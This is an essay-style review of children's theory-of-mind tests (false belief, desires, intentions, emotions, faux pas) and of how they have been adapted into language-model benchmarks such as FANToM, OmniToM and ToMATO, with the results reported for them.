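Children also start to pass appearance tasks at around four. In the basic version, the child only says what an object looks like and what it really is. No second person is involved, so a child could pass just by knowing about the object. The action and emotion tasks demand more because the child has to use someone's belief to predict what that person will do or feel. The emotion task is the harder of the two, and children get better at it between about four and six.

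Second-order tasks need a longer story. The best known is the ice-cream van story, which Perner and Wimmer published in 1985:

1. John and Mary are in the park, where a man is selling ice cream from a van. Mary has no money with her and goes home to get some.
2. While she is away, the man tells John that he is moving to the church.
3. On the way he passes Mary's house and tells her too. John doesn't know this.
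4. John later calls at Mary's house, and her mother says that she has gone to buy an ice cream.

The child is asked where John thinks Mary has gone. The correct answer is the park. Mary is really on her way to the church, but John wrongly believes that she still expects the van to be in the park. Children begin to answer such questions correctly at around five or six. But a child who has forgotten step 3 will think that Mary really does expect the van to be in the park, and will also answer "the park", using only first-order reasoning. Asking whether Mary knows where the van is would reveal that the child had forgotten.

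The ordinary false-belief task may be passable with only a rule about seeing. At about the age when children start to pass it, many begin to fail a question that looks easier. Suppose Sally watches the marble go into the box, leaves the room and comes back. She knows where the marble is, yet some children now say she will look in the basket. The psychologist William Fabricius thinks these children use a rule he calls perceptual access reasoning, by which people who have seen everything get things right and people who have missed something get things wrong. This rule gives the correct answer in the standard story, where Sally misses the move and looks in the basket. It fails in the new story because Sally has been out of the room, so children who use it expect her to make a mistake. On this account, children have no real concept of belief until six or seven.

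Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested this explanation against another: that the easy question confuses children because its answer is so obvious. Their most informative stories had two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. A child who only reports reality would be right about the first and wrong about the second, and a child who uses Fabricius's rule would do the reverse. But the children did well on both.

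Fabricius replied that averaging across ages hid the fact that children of four and a half did no better than chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, answered that many of the youngest children hadn't passed a false-belief test. Among those who had, every age group was right at least 75% of the time. This is a good answer, because the dispute is about what children are doing when they pass. But the analysis was exploratory, and the features Fabricius considers important did make the true-belief question harder overall. Rakoczy and Schidelko accept that children who understand belief may still sometimes fall back on a simpler rule.

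### Bloom and German's objections and the replies

Bloom and German supported their first objection, that passing the false-belief task takes more than theory of mind, with several tasks besides the false photograph. In one, a child watches a marble go into a box, and the experimenter then hides the box and a nearby basket behind a screen. In front of the screen, a second marble goes into a matching box and then moves to a matching basket. The child has to say where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail this task even though nobody in it has a false belief.

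Older children with autism pass both this task and the false-photograph task but fail the false-belief task. This is good evidence that their difficulty is with beliefs, whereas three-year-olds might fail all three tasks for a more general reason. Bloom and German add that beliefs are normally true, so any false-belief task requires a child to override an assumption that is usually correct.

More recent evidence also supports the first objection. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones were as likely as the older ones to pass a false-belief task that did not require overcoming the curse of knowledge.

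The psychologist Alison Gopnik thought the success of three-year-olds on simplified tasks showed at best a fragile understanding in some children under some conditions. Bloom and German concede that simplifying the task lowers the age of success by only about six months to a year. *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, by Perner, Lang and Kloo, examined one of the supposed extra demands, that a child has to hold back the object's real location. If this makes the task hard, success should depend less on self-control when the child only has to explain a character's mistake than when the child has to predict it. But in 56 children, predicting the mistake and explaining it each had a correlation of about 0.65 with a test of self-control. Holding back an answer is therefore unlikely to be the whole difficulty, although the correlation does not show whether self-control helps children learn about beliefs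 or the other way round.

Another reply is that children begin to pass several related tasks at about the same time. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True* treats this as a sign of a major conceptual change. The turtle drawing fits the pattern, since children succeed with it at about four and it has no moving object to remember. Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, describes the disagreement as between empiricists, who think children acquire the concept of belief at about four, and nativists, who think younger children have it but can't yet cope with the task. The evidence seems to favour a mixture of the two views, in which children's understanding does change but the standard task detects the change rather late.

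To support their second objection, that theory of mind includes more than false belief, Bloom and German also point out that children understand pretence and other people's goals before their second birthday. They suggest that psychologists are so attached to false belief because it is the one measure on which young children do badly. Ma, Gao and Xu (2023) offer a serious reply in *ToMChallenges*, a paper about language models. They argue that a valid test has to separate the test-taker's mental state from the other person's. A question about what someone intends often doesn't, because the test-taker can answer by imagining their own intention in the same situation.

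That justifies including false belief in a test, but not leaving out everything else. The turtle task and the task with a toy that is new only to the adult also separate two points of view. Bloom and German wanted to keep the false-belief task too, as a test of one aspect of theory of mind. They thought failure was hard to interpret but success was informative, and remarked that it would be big news if a two-year-old or a chimpanzee passed. They were not considering AI models, which might pass because the test was in their training data.

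### From a tube of sweets to a paragraph of text

Researchers have adapted the contents task, which originally used physical props, into text. In the original, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties and asks what is inside. The child says sweets, and the experimenter opens the tube and reveals pencils. The experimenter then closes it and asks what another person, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains.

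Ma and colleagues wrote a text version in which Neila finds a bag labeled "plate" in an attic and can't see what is inside. She opens it, finds a vest, then closes the bag and puts it back. Juanita then comes into the attic and sees the bag. The question is what Juanita would expect to find in it, and the answer is a plate.

The text supplies several things that the child had to work out. A child has to know what Smarties tubes usually contain and notice that the tube is opaque. In the story, the expected object is printed on a label, and the text states that Neila couldn't see inside. The story also mentions that there is no plate in the bag, which draws attention to the contrast the question depends on. Only two possible contents appear in the story, so a model that always picks the word on the label will be right about Juanita without considering what she has seen.

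The written version also removes some of the original difficulty. The child has just been fooled by the tube and must set aside a vivid discovery, while the model has only read a sentence about a vest. But the written version introduces an ambiguity that a child sitting in front of a closed tube would never face. Its question begins "After Juanita opened the bag", by which time she could see the vest for herself.

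Ma and colleagues asked their questions in six formats, including multiple choice, true or false and completing a paragraph. Three OpenAI models of the time, including GPT-4, answered inconsistently across the formats. Getachew and Saparov (2025) varied the story instead in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*. GPT-4 and DeepSeek's R1 answered every question correctly on an exact copy of the Sally-Anne plot, but on randomly generated stories of the same length, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 75% and R1's to 87%. Familiarity with the plot probably explains at least part of the perfect scores.

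### Benchmarks built on who knows what

Early test sets for language models followed a fixed sequence of events for each type of question, so a model could learn the sequence instead of following the story. ToMi, the 2019 benchmark described earlier, added random distracting sentences and balanced the types of story. It was difficult at first. Ma and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which GPT-3 scored only 55 to 60% on it.

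According to Chen and colleagues' survey, three benchmarks from 2023 extended this work in different directions. Each story in Hi-ToM has five questions, ranging from where an object really is to where one character thinks a second thinks a third thinks a fourth thinks it is. Characters can also tell each other things. But Hi-ToM still tests only beliefs, so a model could improve at it without improving at any other part of theory of mind.

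BigToM follows the order of this section more closely, from perception to belief. A language model fills in a template in which a character either notices a change or misses it. For example, a barista might or might not see a colleague swap the oat milk for almond milk. Some questions ask what the character believes, given what she perceived. Others ask what she will do, without stating her belief, or what she must have believed, given what she did. None of the questions goes beyond first-order beliefs.

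FANToM uses conversations instead of stories. Someone leaves, the others discuss something, and the absent person may come back. The questions ask what that person believes about the missed topic, who could answer a question about it, and who has access to certain information. The answers all depend on who was present for the discussion, so a model that understands the situation should get them all right. FANToM uses the term "illusory" theory of mind for models that get only some right.

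In 2023, GPT-4 got every question right in only 12.3% of FANToM's scenarios, compared with 87.5% for people. Newer models did much better in a 2026 rerun that used a fifth of the benchmark and a new grading method. GPT-5.5 reached 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all passed 60%. The models did better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. They sometimes assumed that a latecomer knew what the others had said earlier, and sometimes left out a person who had plainly been listening.

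These errors concern knowledge as much as belief, and work on improving the models suggests the same. In a method called SimToM, a model first picks out the events a character knows about and then answers from that shortened story. Chen and colleagues report that if models did the first step perfectly, they could nearly solve ToMi and BigToM. But other researchers found that models can often identify who perceived something and still fail to infer what that person believes. The two findings are compatible, because saying who saw one event is easier than removing everything a character missed from a whole story.

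Getachew and Saparov tried to separate reasoning about minds from keeping track of events. They generated stories of 100 events in which people move between rooms, then asked models two questions with the same answer. One was about belief (where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?) and the other was about events (when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did she go?). In the 2026 version of their results, every model tested, including GPT-5.4, answered only the event question correctly more often than only the belief question. On the belief question, GPT-5.4 scored just nine percentage points higher than GPT-4, a model several years older. The comparison between the two questions is slightly unfair, because the event question specifies which moment to look for, while the belief question leaves the model to find that moment among 100 events. Neither this test nor the FANToM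 rerun included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### OmniToM: listing the beliefs themselves

A model can give the right answer about one character while getting the rest of the story wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but also infer that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob didn't see her move it, so he has no reason to think that.

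OmniToM requires a model to write out what every character believes. Its 895 short stories come from ToMBench, a broader benchmark, and have 22,343 labelled statements, or about 25 per story. Roughly a third of the statements are facts about the story rather than a character's beliefs, 57% are first-order beliefs, and nearly all the rest are second-order beliefs.

In the first stage, a model reads a story and lists the facts and beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues score the list with a measure called F1, which combines precision (P), the share of the model's statements that match the reference list, with recall (R), the share of the reference list that the model found:

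F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if a model lists 20 statements and 15 of them match statements in a reference list of 25, then P is 0.75, R is 0.60 and F1 is about 0.67. The overall score, macro F1, is the average F1 across stories. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.63%. The project page for *OmniToM* gives an earlier best of 57.69%, from tests that did not include that model.

In the second stage, the model receives the reference beliefs and labels each one in seven ways, such as whether it is true, how the character came to hold it, and whether the knowledge is private, shared or public. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best overall accuracy, at 85.95%. Models are therefore much better at labelling beliefs they are given than at finding beliefs in a story. They were again weak at working out who knows what. No model exceeded 75% when labelling knowledge as private, shared or public, although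 most exceeded 90% when labelling beliefs as first-order or second-order.

In the first stage, the ranking of the models and the pattern of errors are more trustworthy than exact scores such as 61.63%. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the reference lists, and its F1 against human annotators was only about 73% on a sample of 21 stories. GPT-5 judged whether statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues used Llama 3.3 as the judge instead, scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but the ranking hardly changed.

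Listing beliefs and answering questions were also rather different skills. Gemma 3 27B ranked second at listing beliefs but ninth at answering ToMBench's ordinary questions about the same stories. In other cases, a model answered every question about a story correctly but credited a character with knowing about something that happened while they were away. Scores also varied by type of story. In the earlier round of results, Gemma scored 72% on classic false-belief stories but only 45% on stories about hints.

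## Tests of what others want, intend, feel and mean

Sally looks for her marble because she wants it, and her false belief explains where she looks. The experimenter tells the child that Sally wants the marble, so the child doesn't have to infer this. Psychologists have separate tests of whether children understand what people want, what they intend, how they feel, and what they mean when they don't say it directly.

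A child can often pass these tests by imagining what they themselves would want or feel, unless the character has an unusual wish or reaction.

### Desires

The yummy-yucky task solves this problem by having an adult show a preference for a food that most infants don't prefer. Repacholi and Gopnik offered infants a bowl of crackers and a bowl of raw broccoli, and 93% of the infants preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the infants she looked delighted by the crackers and disgusted by the broccoli, and with the other half she did the reverse. She then held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked, "Can you give me some?" For the second group, the right response was to give her broccoli, even though most of the infants preferred crackers.

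Among the 18-month-olds who gave the experimenter any food, 69% gave her the food she liked when her taste differed from theirs, and 76% did when it matched. The 14-month-olds who gave her food mostly gave crackers, whichever food she liked. This contrast is the study's best-known result, but two thirds of the 14-month-olds gave her nothing. The reported percentages imply that only eight of them responded in the group where tastes differed, and that seven of those eight offered crackers. Among the 18-month-olds in that group, the younger half did no better than chance, and the older half were wrong only 8% of the time. Children therefore usually succeed at about 18 months, but the evidence for this age is weak.

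An infant could also pass by remembering which food made the experimenter smile and offering it to see the smile again. Repacholi and Gopnik reply that the younger infants could have used this strategy but didn't, and that infants found the disgusted face more entertaining. The second reply is stronger, because younger infants may remember less.

Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2007) raise a more basic doubt. Two people who want different foods for themselves aren't in conflict, so an infant could treat it as a plain fact that broccoli is good for her and crackers are good for me. A test of whether children understand that a desire belongs to someone's point of view needs two incompatible desires. For example, one person might want a cat to eat the cracker while another wants it to eat the broccoli instead. A child can't make sense of both desires by treating one outcome as simply good.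 Three-year-olds can say what each person wants in such cases.

Proft et al. (2021) gave the same children desire and false-belief tasks. Three-year-olds were better at saying what people wanted than what they believed, even when the desires were incompatible. This counts against what Rakoczy (2010) calls the symmetry view, which some psychologists still hold and which says that children under four don't understand desires or beliefs as truly subjective. In a competitive game, though, the three-year-olds had trouble choosing the more desired option themselves.

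The difficulty of a desire test also depends on what the child wants at the time. In *Preschoolers' understanding of others' desires*, children had to pick a gift for their mother, whose wishes differed from their own. Three- and four-year-olds did worse than five-year-olds. But in a second experiment, children of all three ages chose better if they had already got what they wanted for themselves. A child who picks the wrong gift may therefore know what their mother wants but be distracted by their own wish.

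The Theory of Mind Scale has an easier, spoken version of the yummy-yucky task. The child says whether they prefer a carrot or a cookie, and the experimenter says that a man likes the other one. The child then says which snack the man will choose. Children usually pass at about three, but they can do so by repeating what the experimenter just told them.

Tests of several desires in one person are much rarer. For example, a girl wants to go out and play but also to stay in and watch a film, and the child being tested has to name both desires when asked what she wants. At about five, children accept that someone can want one thing and then another, but they find it harder to accept that someone can have conflicting desires at the same time. Desires that don't conflict are easier to understand. Five- and six-year-olds who liked only one of two foods still expected a puppet who liked both to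 be happier with some of each than with a serving of one. They weren't answering from their own taste, but they could have used the rule that variety is nice.

Tests of actions that contradict a stated desire are rarer still, and there is no well-established age at which children pass them. In such a test, a boy might say that he wants to swim but stay out of the pool, and the child being tested has to explain why. Any plausible explanation counts. "He's scared of the water" refers to the boy's mind, but "the water is too cold" might refer only to the water, so scoring these answers takes more judgement than scoring a choice between crackers and broccoli.

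### Intentions

A student may want to go to a party and also want to pass tomorrow's exam. If she decides to stay in and study, she intends to study but still wants to go to the party. *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (Ma, Sansom and colleagues, 2023) defines an intention as a choice with commitment, and a desire as something that moves a person without committing them to anything.

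The best-known test of intention for infants involves no language. Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried and failed to do five things. For instance, the adult tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart, but his hand slipped off the end each time. He didn't say anything about failing or look disappointed. The infants were then given the objects, and the correct response was to do what the adult had been trying to do.

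Infants who had seen the adult try and fail completed an average of 4.0 of the five possible actions, compared with 3.8 for infants who had seen him succeed. Those who had seen him merely handle the objects completed 1.0, and those who had seen nothing completed 1.2. Meltzoff then built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off just as the hand had. After watching a person fail, 60% of infants pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% after watching the device.

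An infant might still pass by learning about the objects, without understanding what the adult intends. If a string of beads keeps landing on the rim of a cylinder, the infant may learn that beads go into cylinders. Huang, Heyes and Charman tested this with 19-month-olds in *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*. Some infants saw each object only before and after the action, while a screen hid the action. They completed 48% of the actions, close to the 54% for infants who watched failed attempts. The result is not decisive, because each group had only ten infants and the 48% was not reliably higher than the 25% for infants who had watched the adult simply handle the objects.

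In a second experiment, some infants saw only the relevant parts of the objects placed next to each other, and also completed as many actions as those who watched failed attempts. Huang and Charman (2005) later used videos of the objects' movements and concluded that infants learn partly from how the objects move. Meltzoff's results with the pincers are evidence against this, because few infants responded when the pincers produced the same movements, but he used them with only one of the five objects.

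Meltzoff thought the infants saw people's actions as having goals, but he could not tell whether they also attributed an intention to the person's mind. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's distinction between an intention in action, which is part of doing something on purpose, and a prior intention, which someone forms beforehand and may never act on. Meltzoff doubted that 18-month-olds think about prior intentions. The student's decision to stay in and study is a prior intention, so the failed-action test doesn't cover even a simple plan like this.

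Older children can answer questions about accidents. In *The accidental transgressor*, Killen and colleagues (2011) told children about a pupil who leaves a cupcake in a paper bag and goes outside. A classmate who is tidying up thinks the bag is rubbish and throws it away. One question was whether the classmate thought she was doing something all right. The right answer is yes, because she didn't know about the cupcake. Children who failed a false-belief question were more likely to attribute a bad intention to her. Children therefore usually pass after about age four or five, when they can work out what the classmate believed. But a child could also pass by reasoning that tidying up is good, without noticing the classmate's mistake.

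Beaudoin and colleagues list this task under intentions, although it depends on a false belief. The children also had to judge whether the classmate deserved punishment, a moral question outside Beaudoin and colleagues' definition of theory of mind.

A third group of tests concerns what someone will do next. In an experiment by Phillips, Wellman and Spelke, an actor looks happily at one of two toy kittens. The infant then sees her holding either that kitten or the other one. Researchers measure how long the infant looks, assuming that infants look longer at what they don't expect. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when she held the kitten she had ignored, but eight-month-olds did not. An infant who had learned only that people tend to pick up what they look at would also look longer in that case.

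### Emotions

The table gives one example of each of the most studied kinds of emotion test.

| Test | What happens | Question | Right answer | Usual age | How to be right without considering the person's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reaction | A puppet gets an ice cream | How does he feel? | Happy | Three to four | Know that treats make people happy |
| Atypical reaction | A puppet looks and sounds sad about going to nursery, which the child enjoys | How does he feel? | Sad | About four | Read his face and voice |
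| Hidden emotion | Children laugh at a mean joke about Matt, who doesn't want them to know that he minds | How does he really feel, and how does he try to look? | Sad, but trying to look happy or calm | Five to seven | Assume that people who hide a feeling show the opposite |
| Mixed emotions | A boy gets a bicycle but can't ride it yet and thinks he might fall | How does he feel? | Happy and afraid | About nine | Pick the answer with two feelings in it |

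The puppet tests follow a method that Susanne Denham published in 1986. Before the test, parents say how their child would usually feel in various situations. In the atypical version, the puppet feels the opposite, so the child can't pass by answering with their own feelings. But the experimenter acts out the puppet's emotion, so a child can still pass by reading the puppet's expression, which doesn't count as theory of mind in ATOMS.

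The story about Matt comes from the Theory of Mind Scale, and the idea behind it from work by Paul Harris and colleagues in the 1980s. The child points to a happy, neutral or sad face for each question, and passes if the face for how Matt feels is sadder than the face for how he tries to look. The experimenter tells the child that Matt is hiding his feelings, so the child doesn't have to infer this, only to understand that someone's face and feelings can differ, which is a little like understanding that a sponge can look like a rock.

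The Test of Emotion Comprehension, by Francisco Pons and Paul Harris, brings many of these abilities together. An experimenter reads short stories from a picture book, and the child points to one of four faces or scenes to show how the character feels. There are nine components:

- recognizing facial expressions
- knowing what situations cause which emotions
- emotions that depend on desires
- emotions that depend on beliefs
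- the effect of reminders on emotions
- controlling an emotion
- hiding an emotion
- mixed emotions
- feeling bad after doing wrong

In a study of children aged three to eleven, Pons, Harris and de Rosnay found that most five-year-olds understood the outward parts of emotion, such as expressions and the situations that cause it. Most seven-year-olds also understood how desires and beliefs affect emotions, and that people can hide what they feel. Children came to understand mixed emotions, emotional control and guilt last, between nine and eleven.

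The test also covers beliefs. In its belief story, a rabbit is eating a carrot and doesn't know that a fox is hiding behind a bush. The right answer is that the rabbit is happy, and a child who says "scared" has made the same mistake as one who expects Sally to look in the box. The component on facial expressions falls outside Beaudoin and colleagues' definition of theory of mind. Two of the emotion sub-abilities in ATOMS, control and guilt, are measured only by this test. Two studies support its internal consistency, and two are less favourable.

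### Is it theory of mind to know that funerals are sad?

Tests of typical emotional reactions are hard to tell apart from the cemetery example, which the definition behind ATOMS excludes from theory of mind. If these tests are excluded too, a large part of the research on emotions and several AI benchmarks do not measure theory of mind.

The case for excluding such tests is that a person can pass them by knowing which feelings usually go with which situations, such as happiness with birthdays and sadness with funerals. Someone who answers this way gives the same answer about every mourner, whatever that mourner wants or believes.

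On the other hand, sadness is a mental state, and someone who says the woman in the front row is sad has attributed it to her. This meets Premack and Woodruff's original definition, which doesn't restrict how a person reaches the conclusion. People also use general knowledge in other parts of theory of mind, for instance about what a Smarties tube usually contains.

One practical test is to keep the situation the same and change the person. Suppose one mourner at a funeral has lost her husband, and another barely knew the man and expects to inherit his house. Someone who relies only on a list of which emotions go with which situations will say that both are sad. Someone who considers what each mourner wants will probably answer differently. Yuill and Pearson used this kind of comparison with children aged four to seven and adults in *Children's Understanding of Traits as Causal Mechanisms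 Based on Desires*. From the age of five, children predicted different emotions for characters with different traits in the same situation. Four-year-olds based their predictions of behaviour on whether the situation matched one they had heard about.

Even infants seem to connect emotions with what a character is trying to do. Skerry and Spelke (2014) showed infants a character that either reached a goal or failed to, and then reacted with positive or negative emotion. The infants looked longer at a negative reaction after success than after failure. To respond this way, they would need more than a list of pleasant and unpleasant situations, but a simple rule that success makes people happy would be enough.

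No test fully removes the influence of general knowledge, since someone might also have learned that heirs are sometimes pleased. Tests differ in how much they depend on it, and I would not discard tests of typical reactions entirely.

These questions are weak evidence on their own, but much better evidence when a second question about a different person in the same situation has a different answer.

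### Non-literal communication

In one of Happé's Strange Stories, Helen hopes for a rabbit at Christmas, but her parents give her a set of encyclopedias. She tells them it's just what she wanted. The child taking the test has to say whether this is true and why Helen said it. The right answers are that it isn't true and that she wanted to spare her parents' feelings. Children start giving such answers at around six and keep improving for years.

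The second question matters more than the first because a child can tell that Helen's words are untrue just by comparing them with what she hoped for. But even a good explanation may come from a learned rule that people should be polite about presents. An answer such as "because she didn't want them to be sad" is better evidence of theory of mind than "because you have to say thank you", so the result depends on how carefully the researchers score explanations.

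Irony is harder because the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe the words. Suppose a boy has left his room in a mess and tells his mother, "I did a great job of tidying up." He is probably joking if he knows she has seen the room, and probably lying if he thinks she hasn't. The child being tested has to decide which it is, based on what the boy thinks his mother knows. Six-year-olds can often recognize sarcasm, but they may sometimes do it from an exaggerated tone of voice, or by assuming that praise for something bad is sarcastic. That assumption is wrong when the boy is lying, so a good test includes both versions of the story.

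Baron-Cohen and colleagues adapted the faux pas test for children in 1999. In one story, Kim bakes an apple pie for her uncle Tom and tells him that she made it just for him. He replies that it looks lovely and that he loves pies, except for apple. The child has to answer these questions:

1. Did anyone say something they shouldn't have said?
2. What was it?
3. What kind of pie had Kim made?
4. Did Uncle Tom know that it was an apple pie?

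The right answers are "yes", "that he doesn't like apple pies", "apple" and "no". Children usually do well on the test between the ages of nine and eleven. A child who always says "yes" to the first question would get it right here, so the test also includes stories in which nobody says anything wrong. A child could still answer the first two questions correctly by looking for the rudest remark.

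To fully understand what has gone wrong, the child needs to combine a belief, an emotion and a social norm, and changing any one of them changes the answer.

| What the child needs to understand | Change to the story | What the remark becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tom doesn't know that the pie is apple | He knows | A deliberate insult |
| Kim will feel hurt | Kim thinks his dislike of apple is funny and made the pie to tease him | Part of a joke |
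| People shouldn't criticize a present in front of the person who made it | Tom is judging a baking contest and has to give his opinion | Honest, though perhaps unwelcome |

The story therefore belongs under beliefs and emotions as well as non-literal communication, though it isn't a very good fit for the last, because Tom means exactly what he says. Reviewers of AI benchmarks have disagreed about how to classify FauxPas-EAI, a benchmark based on the faux pas test. Ma, Sansom and colleagues list it under both beliefs and non-literal communication, while Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, in *ToMATO*, list it under beliefs alone.

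### What gets lost in text

Beaudoin and colleagues found that most tests for young children use pictures, toys or other visual support. They cite the faux pas test as one of the few that rely on words alone, and Meltzoff's failed-action test as one of the few that use no words. Text can therefore preserve the faux pas test best and the failed-action test worst.

The failed-action test loses the most when it is put into text. A writer who says that a man "tried to pull the dumbbell apart" states his intention. If the writer says only that his hands moved outwards and one slipped off the end, the reader has to guess what dumbbells are for. The infants watched an unfamiliar movement and saw a purpose in it, and neither version reproduces that. A written test also can't measure how long an infant looks at an unexpected action.

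The yummy-yucky task is also less informative when given to a language model in writing. The text states that the experimenter liked the broccoli, much as the spoken version does, instead of showing her delight. More importantly, the task was informative because the infants wanted the crackers themselves and had to set that preference aside, and a language model doesn't face that conflict.

Emotion tests vary in how much they lose when converted to text. The puppet's sad face becomes the word "sad", which gives away the answer, but the story about Matt was already mostly words. A written sarcasm test leaves out tone of voice, which may make sarcasm harder to recognize but also prevents people from relying on tone. The Strange Stories and the faux pas test lose the least, because the difficulty is in combining facts about the characters, and the story contains all of those facts.

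### Benchmarks of desires, intentions and emotions

In 2019, Sap and colleagues introduced Social IQa, a set of about 38,000 three-option multiple-choice questions about everyday events. In one example, Alex spills the food she has just made all over the floor. The question is what she will want to do next, and the right answer is to mop it up. Other questions concern why somebody did something or how others will feel. In the original tests, the best model scored about 64%, compared with about 84% for people. In 2022, Sap and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 55%. Those models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

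Readers can answer the Social IQa question about Alex spilling food without knowing anything about Alex, because nearly anyone who spills food wants to clean it up. Ma, Sansom and colleagues list the benchmark under intentions and emotions, but Sap and colleagues described it as a test of commonsense reasoning about social interactions, which seems a better description of many of its questions. Those questions resemble the funeral example, and a model could do well on them with a good knowledge of what people usually do.

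EmoBench (Sabour et al., 2024) has 400 handwritten questions, in English and Chinese, divided into two parts. In the first, a model has to identify both what someone feels and why, and some questions depend on the person's own beliefs and experiences. In the second, it has to choose the most effective response to someone in an emotional situation. The second part therefore tests whether a model can apply theory of mind as well as attribute mental states, since a model could understand how a friend feels and still choose unhelpful advice. GPT-4 did best of the models in the original tests, but the models did considerably worse than the average person.

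NegotiationToM (Chan and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between two people who are dividing up food, water and firewood for a camping trip. At various points, a model has to say which supplies each person wants most, what each believes the other wants, and what a speaker is trying to achieve with a remark, such as building rapport. Both people want the same supplies but rank them differently, so general knowledge about camping isn't enough. But people sometimes state their desires openly, which makes them easy to find. The best models of the time did significantly worse than people, even when the models reasoned step by step.

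ToMATO covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. To create it, Shinoda and colleagues had two copies of a language model, Llama 3 70B, play characters with different goals and personalities. Before speaking, each character wrote down a thought that the other could not see. The researchers supplied the opening words of each thought, such as "I want" for a desire, "I will" for an intention and "I feel" for an emotion. Other openings, such as "I think that she feels", prompted second-order thoughts. The questions ask what a character was thinking at a given point, and the right answer is the hidden thought. ToMATO has 5,400 questions about 753 conversations.

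This method produces false beliefs about feelings, wishes and intentions, which few other benchmarks have. For example, Bob may think that Alice is relieved when she is frustrated. Hiding the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities made such mistakes more common. Human judges found them in 51% of the cases they checked, compared with 30.5% when the characters could see everything.

The method also has weaknesses. The categories depend on a thought's opening words, but a thought that begins "I want" may describe a firm plan, which is closer to an intention. The wrong answers are other thoughts that the same character had in the conversation. A model can therefore fail by picking something the character wanted a few turns earlier, which is a mistake about timing as much as about desires.

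The next table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers. A "false belief" question is about one character's mistaken view of the other's mental state.

| Mental state | People, first-order | GPT-4o mini, first-order | People, false belief | GPT-4o mini, false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 87.5 | 76.3 | 84.4 | 60.2 |
| Intentions | 96.9 | 80.1 | 78.1 | 47.4 |
| Desires | 93.8 | 81.9 | 78.1 | 71.8 |
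| Emotions | 93.8 | 77.2 | 71.9 | 72.0 |
| Knowledge | 96.9 | 73.3 | 93.8 | 58.6 |

Over the whole benchmark, people scored 87.3% and GPT-4o mini 73.5%. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest of the nine models, at 77.9%, but it may have had an advantage because a closely related model wrote the conversations. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind the best models of late 2026. The human scores are rough because each comes from only 32 questions, so a single answer changes a score by about three points.

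Even so, the differences between categories are large enough to be interesting. GPT-4o mini matched people on false beliefs about emotions but scored about 31 points lower than they did on false beliefs about intentions. On ordinary first-order questions, it scored higher for intentions than for emotions. Testing only whether the model could identify what a character intends would have missed how often it gave wrong answers when another character had misread that intention.

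## Whether the parts are separate abilities

Beaudoin and colleagues sorted tests by subject matter, so their seven categories may not correspond to seven abilities. Similarly, sorting arithmetic questions into those about apples and those about buses would not make them two kinds of arithmetic. Psychologists still disagree about how many abilities there are. Dowker and Frye (2025), in *Theory of mind in relation to other cognitive abilities, volume II*, describe continuing debate over whether theory of mind is a single entity.

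Theory of mind could be one ability with many expressions. Montgomery, Tompkins and Feng (2024), in *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, explain why one might expect this. Anyone who makes sense of Sally's search uses the concepts of seeing, believing and wanting together, so people who are good with one ought to be good with the others. Theory of mind could also be a family of related abilities, or a loose label for skills that have little to do with each other.

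These views predict different correlations between tests. A correlation of 0 means people's scores on one test don't help predict their scores on another, and a correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall exactly together.

| If theory of mind is... | Correlations, apart from measurement error | What a benchmark should cover |
|---|---|---|
| One ability | High between all tests | A few good tests of any part could stand for the rest |
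| Several related abilities | High within a part, moderate between parts | Every part, with a score for each; an overall score also means something |
| A loose label for unrelated skills | High within a skill, close to zero between skills | Every skill; an overall score means little |

Yeung and colleagues set two conditions for saying that theory of mind has real components. Tests of the same component have to correlate more strongly than tests of different components, and the components still have to correlate with each other. If they didn't, there would be no reason to call them components of the same thing. Psychologists have found this pattern in executive function, the skills people use to control their attention and behaviour. Holding back a response and switching between tasks are partly separate skills, but people who are good at one tend to be good at the other.

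### What the order of development can show

Wellman and Liu's Theory of Mind Scale consists of five tasks that preschoolers usually master in sequence. Researchers who have replicated the scale include Hiller, Weber and Young, who tested 68 children aged two to five in *The validity and scalability of the theory of mind scale*. *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben* also replicated it, with 107 German children, but the children did better, and their answers fitted the scale more closely, when the tasks came in order of difficulty.

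Unrelated skills can form a scale, so a regular order doesn't show that children are progressing in a single ability. Most children learn to walk before they can count to ten, and to count to ten before they can tie their shoelaces, but these are three separate skills.

A perfect scale can also produce very weak correlations. Suppose that 100 children of the same age take an easy task and a hard one. Ninety pass the easy task. Ten pass the hard one, and all ten also pass the easy one. The children fit the scale perfectly, yet the correlation between the two tasks is only 0.11, because most children pass one and fail the other. A low correlation between tests of very different difficulty is therefore weak evidence that they measure different abilities.

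Factor analysis is a more direct way to look for a single ability. It estimates how many hidden variables, or factors, are needed to explain the correlations among a set of tests. *Same or different?* applied it to a theory-of-mind scale for children with and without disabilities. A one-factor model fitted every group well, but only after the researchers allowed for an extra correlation between the two easiest tasks, which resemble each other. This supports a single ability in early childhood, at least for the few things the scale tests.

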